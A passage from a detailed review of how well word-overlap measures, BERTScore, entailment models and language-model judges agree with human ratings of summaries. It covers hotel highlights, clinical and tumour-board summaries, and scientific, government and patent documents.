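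The older entailment models failed partly because almost all their probabilities of entailment were close to 0 or 1, which left little basis for ranking the highlights. The strongest correlation from either model was 0.18, and it was in the wrong direction, since people tended to find less fault with the highlights that one model scored as more contradictory. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that trained measures learn the errors of older summarisers and miss those of newer ones. That is plausible, but ModernBERT also had more training data and can process much longer texts, so its age may not be the reason it did better.

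### Marking errors in 496 highlights

In the second test, people and language-model judges looked for errors in a fresh set of highlights written by Gemini 1.5 Flash. 124 crowd workers marked faulty words in 496 of them, with two workers on each highlight. They labelled each error as non-checkable (missing from the description), misleading (taken out of context) or incorrect (contradicting the description). The judges, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemma 3, were given the same three categories and had to give a reason for every error.

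The table shows how many of the 496 highlights fell into each category. A highlight can contain several types of error, so some rows add up to more than 496.

| Annotator | No error | Non-checkable | Misleading | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, group A | 288 | 87 | 98 | 39 |
| Crowd workers, group B | 287 | 118 | 85 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 | 347 | 11 | 96 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 172 | 121 | 199 |
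| o3-mini | 492 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

GPT-4o flagged problems in 96% of the highlights, often for nonsensical reasons. o3-mini flagged only four highlights, all correctly. Gemma 3's totals were closest to the workers', but it almost never used the non-checkable category.

Gemma 3's totals were similar to people's, but it often marked different words. If any overlap between two marks counts as a match, the F1 between the two groups of workers was 0.34 on longer descriptions and 0.28 on shorter ones. Gemma 3's F1 with the workers was between 0.16 and 0.23, and GPT-4o's was between 0.19 and 0.29. The paper concludes that no model reached the human baseline, but its figures include exceptions. On shorter descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with group B slightly better than group A did. When a match also required the same type of error, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.15 with group A, against 0.11 between the two groups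 of people. GPT-4o could exceed the human baseline while marking nearly everything only because that baseline was very low.

The workers were indeed unreliable. Schmidtová and colleagues planted two checks. One was a highlight that promised views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Although 76% of the workers marked an error in it, only 39% chose the right type. The other highlight had no errors, and 51% of the workers correctly marked none. Only 33% passed both checks (24% in an earlier version of the paper). The paper contrasts this 33% with Gemma 3 and o3-mini passing the easy check, which exaggerates the models' advantage because the workers' figure covers both checks.

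Experts at the company then checked 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. Two of the 28 real errors were serious enough to risk a compensation claim or harm to the company's reputation. The researchers suspect that workers marked a fact as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in a long description. The researchers had spent nearly £800 on the annotations and still used them to test the judges, because they could not annotate enough highlights themselves.

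### Did the judges really lose?

Some of the evidence against the judges holds despite the bad labels, and neither model was usable with these prompts. Since the workers marked too many errors, the true share of faulty highlights was probably well below the 42% they reported, so GPT-4o's 96% was even further off. If about half of the workers' marks were wrong, perhaps 100 highlights still had a real error, and o3-mini flagged four.

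But the study does not show that word overlap beats a language-model judge, because the two did different tasks. Word overlap was used to rank highlights, and the ranking was compared with the opinions of about 20 people per highlight. The judges had to find the exact words in error and name the type of error, and their answers were compared with those of two people per highlight. The study did not have the judges rate the first 120 highlights.

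The paper's appendix scores the overlap measures against the second set of labels, where they do much worse. Word overlap had a correlation of 0.17 with the number of workers who found an error, and ModernBERT had 0.22. Schmidtová and colleagues attribute this to the coarse scale, which has only three values, for none, one or both of the workers finding an error. A coarse scale lowers a correlation, but probably not from 0.63 to 0.17, so the noise in the labels and the change of summariser must account for some of the drop.

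The prompt may also have contributed to the judges' poor results. The workers' guidelines defined each type of error at length and gave an example of each. The judges got one line per type and a single example, which contained two errors. When GPT-4o marked too much, the researchers added an error-free example and told it to ignore rounded numbers and stronger adjectives. It then marked even more, so better instructions might not have fixed the problem.

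o3-mini did much better on a similar task in another study. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, a team that includes all three researchers from the hotel study, had models and people mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. Their workers had to pass a qualification task first, and the models received the same detailed guidelines as the workers. There o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of Gemini 2.0 mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between two human annotators. Removing the detailed guidelines lowered the scores of both models on which the team tried it.

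Even the qualified workers were often wrong. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 of the workers' marks and judged 45% fully correct. They judged 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct, in a sample that also included a harder task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles.

The three hotel judges are also old by now. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) groups GPT-4o with older models, separately from newer ones like GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) tested more recent judges on marking errors in translations. On most measures, people still agreed with each other more than with the models, though never above an F1 of 0.51. The exception was recognising passages with no errors, where Qwen3.5-397B agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. This matters for hotels because GPT-4o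 almost never recognised error-free passages in the highlights.

Question answering gives a fairer comparison. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), graduate students judged whether 544 answers by four models were fully supported by a given passage. Word overlap, the share of an answer's words that occur in the passage, had a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with their verdicts. GPT-4, then a strong judge, reached 0.55, and GPT-3.5, a weak one, reached 0.24. I expect a similar pattern on the hotel highlights, though current judges would probably beat overlap by more.

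### Reviews merged into one text

Reviews give similar results. Slobodkin, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context*, studied a task in which a model receives eight reviews of a hotel or other business, with certain passages marked, and has to write one text that conveys all of the marked content and nothing else. Three of the researchers rated 100 such texts from 1 to 7 for faithfulness and for coverage, which is close to relevance. Each measure compared the text with the marked passages, and these are the Kendall correlations:

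| Measure | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 precision | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Entailment, sentence by sentence | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Model trained to check coverage | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Precision correlated with faithfulness but not with coverage, as one would expect. The paper gives very narrow intervals, such as 0.54 to 0.55 for ROUGE-1 precision, but these describe the average over 1,000 resamples. With 100 texts, the correlation itself is uncertain by about 0.1 either way.

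The best-performing entailment score came from FLAN-T5-XXL, a general language model that Slobodkin and colleagues prompted to determine whether the marked passages implied each sentence. This is a simple kind of language-model judge, so the study compares a judge with word overlap on the same task, and the judge did modestly better.

This set-up also suits word overlap. Faithfulness meant keeping to the marked passages, so a true statement from an unmarked part of a review counted as an error, and it usually contained words that the marked passages did not. One of the two models that wrote the texts was never given the marks. Its texts probably departed from the marked passages more often, so some of a measure's correlation could come just from differences between the two models.

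### When overlap should work

Word overlap has to be calculated as the share of the summary's words that appear in the source. In the question-answering study, the share of the answer's words found in the passage worked, but F1, which also counts how much of the passage the answer repeats, had a correlation of −0.10.

For word overlap to work, the summary also has to reuse the source's words. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) uses the share of words missing from the source to detect unsupported text in training data, and says this makes sense only if the two texts are in the same language and known to be very similar. Hotel highlights mostly meet that condition, and patent summaries may too, since exact wording matters in patents, but conversation often doesn't. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021) tested overlap, BERTScore and other measures on chatbot replies that were supposed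 to draw on a given text. All of them gave higher average scores to unsupported replies that copied long phrases than to supported replies in new words.

The same study found that the measures also did better when the source text was short, averaging 27 words, than when it averaged 215 or 271. A long document contains most of the common words, so an invented sentence will match some of them by chance.

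Word overlap is best at catching additions, meaning content absent from the source. The second set of hotel labels is weak, but on it the correlation for word overlap was 0.16 for non-checkable errors, 0.09 for misleading ones and 0.05 for incorrect ones. Additions seem to be the most common error language models make. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) classed 95% of the faithfulness errors in summaries of books as additions. That would favour word overlap, but the length of books works against it.

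Finally, word overlap is suitable only when omissions don't matter. For each hotel the system writes about ten highlights to rank and sample, so no single highlight has to cover everything. By contrast, *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the most precise model in Portuguese, Grok 4.3, scored 0.89 for precision but covered only 0.46 of the important facts, and it ranked last once the score included coverage. Schmidtová and colleagues recommend word overlap as a cheap check alongside other measures, and warn against using it alone to claim that one system is better than another.

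## Clinical summaries

If a summary leaves out a blood thinner, a doctor who reads it instead of the patient's record cannot tell from the text that the drug is missing. That omission could harm the patient, unlike leaving the pool out of a hotel highlight.

Doctors use summaries because the records are so long. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* that one in five patients admitted to hospital has a record about as long as *Moby Dick*. According to *DistillNote* (2025), more than half of a clinical note may duplicate other text. What a summary should keep depends on the reader. A radiologist about to describe an abdominal scan needs the symptoms that led to the referral, earlier operations, laboratory results and previous scans, but little else.

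Small errors also do more harm in clinical summaries than in news summaries, because a doctor may treat a patient based on one number. Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, found a summary that gave a patient's temperature as 39.0 °C, a fever, when the record had a normal 36.6 °C. Another summary added alcohol abuse that was not in the record. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, warn that such mismatches can compromise patient safety.

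### Summaries of medical studies in 2023

*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence of such disagreement in a related task, summarising several studies of one medical question. It used reviews from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The source documents were the abstracts of the studies each review cited, and the reference summary was the review's conclusion. Two annotators with undergraduate training in biomedicine checked 597 summaries by six systems. They recorded whether each summary was fluent and whether it matched the reference on three points: the patients, treatment and outcome; the direction of the effect; and the strength of the claim.

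ROUGE and BERTScore, which also used the reference, had correlations between −0.04 and 0.04 with all of these judgments. The cosine similarity of sentence embeddings did little better, with a highest correlation of 0.14. These results are poor even for similarity measures, because the annotators were also judging agreement with the reference.

The measures did no better at ranking the systems. One system, SciSpace, came first on BERTScore and on all three versions of the cosine, and second on ROUGE. Human raters put it last for fluency, last for matching the patients, treatment and outcome, and last in pairwise comparisons. Calculated from the published ranks, the Spearman correlation between BERTScore's order and the human order for patients, treatment and outcome is −0.77. With only six systems, chance could produce a correlation this strong, so the negative sign means little.

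Stock phrases probably contributed. The systems had learned to repeat long runs of words from their training summaries, and some seven-word runs occurred in up to 70% of a system's output. A phrase such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" overlaps with every reference that has the same conclusion, even if the system's summary names the wrong drug. Wang and colleagues had more success with a narrower measure, which used a trained model to extract the patients, treatments and outcomes from both texts and counted the matches. This count had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgments of the same elements and almost no correlation with the other qualities.

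Later studies of medical texts also favour measures that use a language model or a trained evaluator. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63 for coverage and 0.55 for factuality when the summaries were compared with the study abstracts. Its coherence scores agreed only weakly with human ratings. For summaries of clinical conversations, *Expert evaluation of large language models for clinical dialogue summarization* (2025) reports that ROUGE may be unreliable, while UniEval, a small trained evaluator, correlated well with human ratings.

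### A pilot in which BERTScore came out ahead

Vasilev and colleagues got a different result in December 2025. Six open-weight language models summarised 30 Russian health records of 1,450 to 4,216 words for a radiologist who had to describe an abdominal CT scan. Four physicians wrote the reference summaries. Small panels drawn from 18 experts agreed on scores from 1 to 5 for the relevance, completeness, redundancy, coherence, and grammar and terminology of each of the 180 machine summaries. They also recorded whether each summary contained a hallucination.

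The two judges were Qwen3 14B and a compressed version of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. Vasilev and colleagues chose small models because privacy law limits the use of outside services for patient data and they wanted models that would run on modest hardware. Qwen3 14B gave a 5 to nearly every summary written by a larger Qwen model, so they dropped it and continued with Mistral. The table gives correlations with the experts' scores. The last column comes from a regression that combined all the similarity measures with all of Mistral's scores.

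| Quality | BERTScore, against the reference | Mistral as judge | Everything combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.610 | 0.585 | 0.688 |
| Coherence | 0.406 | 0.224 | 0.471 |
| Grammar and terminology | 0.377 | 0.247 | 0.463 |
| Hallucinations | 0.226 | 0.217 | 0.355 |

(The paper prints identical figures for completeness and redundancy, probably through a copying error, so the table omits both.)

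BERTScore's lead on relevance is negligible. With 180 summaries, a correlation of 0.61 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.69, and the true uncertainty is larger because the summaries cover only 30 patients. The correlations in the combined column are also inflated, because the regression was fitted and tested on the same summaries. Twelve predictors unrelated to the ratings would reach a correlation of about 0.26 on a sample this size, not far below the 0.355 for hallucinations.

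Vasilev and colleagues suggest that BERTScore works better on long texts and is more specialised than Mistral. The reference summaries seem a simpler explanation for BERTScore's advantage. A physician had already picked out what mattered in each record, and BERTScore used the result, while Mistral had to find the important points in several thousand words by itself. To get this advantage, a hospital would need a physician to summarise every record before it could score the machine's version.

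No method detected hallucinations well, though the experts found them in more than a quarter of the summaries. In the 30 summaries by the larger Qwen model, the experts marked nine hallucinations, and each judge caught two. Mistral's written comments were sometimes better than its scores. In one case it correctly flagged the phrase "serious condition" as unsupported by the record, but deducted the points under grammar.

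In a follow-up with partly the same team, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, tested six judges with 21 to 33 billion parameters on 180 summaries of 30 records. They report Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, which for two raters is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is Spearman's correlation, so even unrelated scores give a W of about 0.5. The best result for relevance was 0.76, from Mistral on a 5-point scale, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.52. Using a scale of 4, 5, 7 or 10 points made no consistent difference to agreement, but it could change how a judge rated the same summary. Mistral rated one summary's completeness 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5 and 6 out of 7, but only 4 out of 10.

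The two papers report the same average expert scores but attach them to different summarising models, so it is unclear which model wrote the best summaries. The follow-up also describes comparing summaries with the source, whereas the pilot describes comparing them with references written by physicians. The pilot's version is more likely because it details how the physicians wrote the references.

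### A validated form and a stronger judge

Croxford's team started with a rating form, the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9). *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how they adapted it from an older form for doctors' notes that did not cover hallucinations. Raters judge whether a summary is cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised (it connects the facts instead of listing them) and free of stigmatising language. Hallucinations count under "accurate" and omissions under "thorough". The item on stigmatising language is a yes-or-no question, and the other eight are scored from 1 to 5, with a description of each grade.

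Three language models wrote 200 summaries, each covering three to five of a real patient's previous visits. Seven physicians of different specialties and seniority rated them from the point of view of the doctor about to see the patient, though not every physician rated all 200. Croxford and colleagues used 160 summaries to develop the judges and 40 to test them. Each judge received the notes, the summary, the doctor's specialty and the rating form, and scored every summary seven times. In the test, they compared the median of each judge's seven scores with the physicians' median.

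Their main result is an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from the things rated and how much from disagreement between raters. The version they used is

ICC(3,k) = (MS_items − MS_error) / MS_items

where MS_items measures how far the items' average ratings differ from one another, and MS_error measures what remains after subtracting each item's average and each rater's average. A perfect match gives 1. So does a judge that is exactly one point too strict every time, because the subtraction removes the constant difference.

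The k means that the figure describes the reliability of an average of k ratings. Here there are two, the physicians' median and the judge's. An average is more reliable than either of its parts, so the agreement between the two medians is lower. The formula for converting it is ICC / (2 − ICC), which gives the third column:

| Judge | ICC(3,k) | Converted to a single rating | Krippendorff's alpha |
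|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, with five examples | 0.818 | 0.69 | 0.677 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.762 | 0.62 | 0.613 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.733 | 0.58 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.57 | 0.574 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.721 | 0.56 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.20 | 0.151 |

The converted figures are close to alpha for most judges except Mixtral. Mixtral matches GPT-4o on ICC, but it typically scored a point higher than the physicians, which lowers alpha but not ICC. o3-mini's alpha of 0.677 just reaches the range usually taken to support tentative conclusions.

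The 95% interval for o3-mini's ICC, 0.772 to 0.854, is too narrow for 40 summaries. It fits roughly 300 pairs of scores, so the calculation evidently pooled the items on the form. Pooling can inflate a judge's ICC. Suppose physicians give one summary 5 for "comprehensible" and 2 for "synthesised", and give another 4 and 3. A judge that gives both summaries 5 and 3 does not distinguish between them, yet its ICC over the four pairs of scores is 0.94 because it matches the physicians in scoring "comprehensible" higher than "synthesised". It is unclear how much pooling affected o3-mini's ICC of 0.818, since Croxford and colleagues give only one pooled figure per judge.

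They also replaced one physician at a time with o3-mini and found no significant change in the panel's ICC, but this is a weak test because the other six physicians remained on the panel. A second test on 31 summaries of patients' diagnoses, from another hospital's records, gave an ICC of 0.710, so the result was not limited to one hospital.

An evaluation with o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, while a physician took around ten minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. Training on the physicians' scores also helped weak models, raising Llama 3.1 8B from 0.332 to 0.560. A group of o3-mini agents that discussed each summary did worse than o3-mini alone (0.768) and cost three times as much.

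### Tumour boards and TBFact

At a tumour board, specialists in surgery, radiotherapy and drug treatment decide together how to treat a cancer patient. Someone must first summarise the case, which can take from five minutes to more than an hour. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (Yim, Damm and colleagues, 2026) compares oncologists' ratings with automatic scores for case summaries written by several language models.

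The paper's measure, TBFact, uses a language model to split both the summary and an oncologist's reference into facts, such as a diagnosis or a treatment, each with attributes such as a date or body part. Another step checks whether the other text supports each fact. A fact scores one point if the other text supports all of it, half a point if it supports the main part but not an attribute, and zero otherwise. Precision is the average score of the summary's facts, and recall is the average score of the reference's facts.

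Suppose a reference lists cancer in the right lung, surgery in March and a blood thinner, and the summary lists cancer in the left lung and surgery in March. The surgery scores one point, and the cancer scores half a point because the lung is wrong. Dividing the 1.5 points by the summary's two facts gives a precision of 0.75, dividing them by the reference's three facts gives a recall of 0.5, and F1 is 0.6. A wrong month would lower the score by the same amount as the wrong lung.

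The table shows agreement with the oncologists' overall ratings of the opening description of the case. Each figure is the average of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations. BLEU, ROUGE and these versions of TBFact compared the summary with the reference. The judge was a GPT model, and the article's main text doesn't specify what it compared the summary with.

| Measure | Molecular tumour boards, US | Regional cancer centre, US | Stanford | Essen, Germany |
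|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ROUGE | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Judge, one general score | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Judge, overall score alongside three others | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| TBFact recall | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| TBFact F1 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

None of the measures agreed closely with the oncologists. TBFact did best on the molecular boards, and the judge did best at Stanford, where summaries could have at most 999 characters. Yim and colleagues suggest that counting facts helps mainly with longer summaries. The Stanford figures come from only 100 summaries, so the ranking of the measures there could easily change.

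At the regional cancer centre, every measure failed to predict the oncologists' ratings. Yim and colleagues point out that 91% of the ratings were 4 or 5, which leaves little variation to predict. That can't be the whole reason, because the ratings at Essen varied about as little and the judge reached a correlation of 0.30 there. Two other differences probably matter. At Essen, the four summarising models' average ratings ranged from 2.93 to 3.67, so some of the correlation could come from recognising the weakest model, while the models at the cancer centre were closer together. The cancer centre also had 13 oncologists with different rating habits, compared with one at Essen. The judge's agreement with individual oncologists at the centre ranged from −0.08 to 0.43, and was lowest for the one who gave the most ratings.

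Some of those ratings look careless. In one published example, the oncologist's own summary puts a lung tumour in the right upper lobe, but the oncologist gave 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy to a machine summary that puts it in the left upper lobe. Either the oncologist's summary or the rating must be wrong, and a measure that penalised the mismatch would have agreed less with the oncologist's ratings.

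Oncologists also graded the facts by hand for some summaries. On the molecular boards, TBFact's recall agreed well with their manual count of the reference's facts (0.71), but the manual count correlated only weakly with the same doctors' overall ratings (0.35). The summaries contained fewer than half of the reference's facts and still averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 out of 5, so the doctors apparently accepted many choices of detail other than their own. To match the overall ratings, the score would have to give more weight to facts that affect treatment, since checking facts more accurately would not be enough. Yim and colleagues conclude that counting all facts equally does not reproduce a doctor's overall judgment.

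They also tried a version without a reference, which checks the summary's facts against the whole patient history. At Essen, its correlation with the overall ratings was 0.14, half that of the reference version. The scores ran high because a long history contains support for almost any fact, including trivial ones. This version measures faithfulness and ignores omissions, so its weak correlation with an overall rating is unsurprising. Comparing its scores with the oncologists' ratings of factual accuracy would be a fairer test.

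### Why the results point in different directions

The 0.82 for Croxford's judge, o3-mini, and the 0.59 for the pilot's, Mistral, are closer than they look, because o3-mini's figure is 0.69 on the scale of a single rating. It also pools several qualities, while Mistral's is for relevance alone. The choice of judge matters even more, since with the same summaries and form the single-rating figure ranged from 0.20 to 0.69. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen, the closest in size to Mistral, got 0.56. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found the same order in question answering rather than summarising, with correlations with physicians of 0.76 for a GPT-4 judge, 0.51 to 0.61 for four open-weight judges and 0.41 for BERTScore.

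The two studies also don't contradict each other on similarity measures, because Croxford and colleagues didn't run any on their summaries. They had no physician-written references for the main test, so BERTScore would have had to compare the summaries with the notes, and it loses the advantage it had in the pilot when used that way. The Moscow study didn't test whether a strong judge would have beaten BERTScore with references available to both.

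The pilot's correlations for relevance are much higher than the tumour-board ones because its expert scores were more spread out. Its summarisers ranged from very weak to good, with average relevance scores from 2.4 to 3.8, and individual scores varied widely around those averages. For grammar, where most of the pilot's models averaged above 4.2, the correlations were lower for both BERTScore and Mistral.

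The effect of the rubric is harder to assess. Croxford and colleagues credit much of their success to precise definitions of every item and grade. Borisov and colleagues got their best agreement on most criteria when the prompt described only the ends of the scale or no grades at all, but their descriptions were short phrases such as "high relevance" and had not been tested in a validation study.

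Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, give reason to doubt that a good rating form is enough to make language models agree with experts. Six open-weight judges with 24 to 235 billion parameters rated German clinical summaries on criteria that largely match PDSQI-9. On summaries of medical reports, the experts differed from their median rating by 0.53 points on average, and every judge differed from it by more. For succinctness, the judges were off by more than a point. On summaries of nursing notes, most judges were about as close to the median as the human raters were.

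In Pakull's study, replacing the expert panel with a judge changed the category of 57% of the individual scores. Yet the judges' overall agreement with the experts on these two tasks was between 0.62 and 0.87 on Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected coefficient. Croxford's o3-mini scored 0.83, inside that range. AC2 can stay high even when many scores change because Pakull's version penalises a one-point miss only lightly. The two studies may therefore have drawn opposite conclusions from judges that performed fairly similarly, with Croxford relying on overall agreement and Pakull on the number of scores that would change.

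### Finding the errors themselves

Whether a judge catches dangerous errors matters more to a hospital than its overall score. Pakull and colleagues had language-model judges flag clinical errors in letters to cancer patients. The judges caught between 13% and 90% of the errors, depending on the model and prompt. The judge that caught the most errors agreed least with the experts overall, which suggests it raised many false alarms. Letting a model reason before answering made its flags more precise but also made it miss more errors. Under the most detailed prompt, the share it caught fell from 90% to 62%.

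Checking individual statements against the record looks more promising. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFact, a system by Chung and colleagues that searches a patient's record for evidence on each statement and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. Three clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays. VeriFact agreed with their combined verdict on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of smaller claims. The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of the claims from machine-written accounts, but on only 66.6% of the sentences that doctors wrote.

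These percentages aren't corrected for chance, and they would look high if most statements were true. VeriFact also tended to mark doctors' sentences as unsupported, because doctors sometimes wrote things they knew about the patient that weren't in the record.

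## Long documents, patents, and Spanish and Basque summaries

Clinical records are one kind of text that differs a lot from short English news. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 14 automatic measures and several language-model judges with human ratings in seven collections. Three contain news summaries, and the others contain summaries of scientific papers, government reports, Reddit posts and patents. No measure did well on all seven, though some of the correlations are based on too few systems to mean much.

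The judges were three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B and a 32-billion-parameter model called Linkbricks. Each rated summaries from 1 to 5 and explained its rating in a sentence or two. The researchers also combined the three judges' ratings by averaging them, by taking a majority vote, or by giving the scores and reasons to a fourth model, Phi-4, which made the final decision. All four models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

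The table shows selected Kendall correlations. The paper calls faithfulness "accuracy" and relevance "coverage". The table uses the trained version of SummaC, which checks whether source sentences entail each summary sentence.

| | SummEval, faithfulness | Papers, faithfulness | Papers, relevance | Reports, faithfulness | Reports, relevance | Patents, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems | 120 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 10 |
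| ROUGE-1 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.15 | −0.46 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| SummaC | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | −0.12 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.00 | −0.31 | 0.80 |
| Linkbricks 32B | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.60 |
| Vote of the three | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
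| Phi-4 decides | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.57 | −0.03 | 1.00 |

The first row is inferred from the correlations. The paper lists 23 systems for *SummEval* and six for the patents, but the correlations are all values that are possible with 16 and five systems, respectively.

### The same news summaries, compared with the article

On *SummEval*, ROUGE-L and BERTScore look much better here than in 2020, when their correlations with the experts' consistency ratings were 0.15 and 0.04 (for BERTScore's F1). The ratings are the same, but in 2020 the measures compared each summary with human-written references. Nguyen and colleagues used no references, so the measures compared each summary with the article.

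Overlap with the article mostly rewards length and copying. An earlier patent study from the same group, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization*, reported ROUGE as F1. Against a source, that works out as

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the source)

For a 400-word article, a 90-word summary that copies whole sentences shares all 90 words and scores 180/490, or 0.37. A 60-word summary that shares 45 of its words scores 90/460, or 0.20, even if it is just as accurate. *SummEval*'s extractive systems wrote the longest summaries and made the fewest errors, so they rank near the top both on a score like this and in the experts' ratings. In the 2020 results, the density of copying alone correlated with consistency at 0.65. The higher figures for ROUGE-L and BERTScore therefore don't show that either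 can pick the more faithful of two systems that write their own sentences.

BLEU fails in this set-up because of its brevity penalty. If the article is six times as long as the summary, the penalty multiplies the score by exp(1 − 6), or about 0.007. The resulting scores are too close to zero to rank summaries reliably. BLEU's correlation with faithfulness was −0.21 on *SummEval* and −0.61 on the scientific papers.

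The vote's 0.84 means it put about 110 of the 120 pairs of systems in the experts' order. This is a strong result for three small models, but it is based on averages over 100 articles. The small judges also ranked the systems for fluency with correlations of 0.69 to 0.76. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, however, the two judges were tested summary by summary and had negative alphas on fluency.

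Two other news collections give a harder test. Each contains summaries by a single system, so a measure gains nothing by telling copying systems from the rest. The correlations must be over individual summaries, of which there are 239 from XSum and 235 from CNN/DailyMail:

| Measure | XSum, by BART | CNN/DailyMail, by Bottom-Up |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore | 0.02 | 0.31 |
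| SummaC | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Linkbricks 32B | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Vote of the three | 0.62 | 0.65 |

This is the study's best evidence for judges. Every judge beat SummaC on both collections. Word overlap and BERTScore detected nothing on XSum, where summaries reuse little of the article's wording. But on the Reddit posts the judges had no clear advantage, and no method exceeded 0.38 on any quality.

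The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that combining judges consistently beats using one. On *SummEval*, Linkbricks alone beat the vote for relevance (0.85 against 0.76) and coherence (0.76 against 0.57). On the government reports, Linkbricks got 0.66 for faithfulness, the best result of any method, while the vote got 0.34 because the two weaker judges could outvote Linkbricks.

### Scientific papers and government reports

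The judges did worst on the longer documents. For the faithfulness of scientific paper summaries, SummaC's correlation with human ratings was 0.70, while no judge or combination of judges got above 0.40. For the relevance of government report summaries, the combined judges' correlation was about zero. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to length. By their count, the documents average more than 27,000 words.

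That count is almost certainly in characters. The same table lists an average of 105 words for XSum summaries, which are one sentence long, and 343 for *SummEval* summaries, although those by LEAD-3, among the longest, averaged 87. It lists 9,754 words for the patents, but Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2024 that most patents in the same collection had between 1,000 and 2,500. At six characters per word, the papers and reports average about 4,500 words. All the judges can process a text that long, so this experiment doesn't test their input limits. It may still show small models missing details in a text ten times as long as a news article.

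Small samples are another reason for caution, since people rated summaries of only 17 papers and 17 reports, by 12 systems. With 12 systems, a measure that assigned scores at random would have a correlation between −0.43 and 0.43 about 95% of the time. SummaC's 0.70 is far outside that range, but the judges' 0.40 is inside it. Results also varied with the procedure. For Llama's faithfulness ratings on the scientific papers, the paper gives −0.35 in one table and −0.12 in another.

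The zeros for relevance may come partly from the experts and the judges answering different questions. Experts marked each sentence of a summary as relevant or not, and the human score is the average. A summary of three relevant sentences would get full marks, however much it left out. The judges were asked how well the summary covered the document's important information, a criterion that penalises omissions.

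BERTScore's correlation of −0.46 on the government reports means it put only about 18 of the 66 pairs in the same order as the human raters did. If the researchers used one of the usual models, which cut off long inputs, BERTScore compared each summary with only the first page or so of the report and gave low scores to summaries that drew on later pages. The paper still recommends embedding-based measures for checking the coverage of long documents, although its own results contradict this. SummaC and ROUGE-L did much better on coverage, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.55.

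### Stronger judges and longer texts

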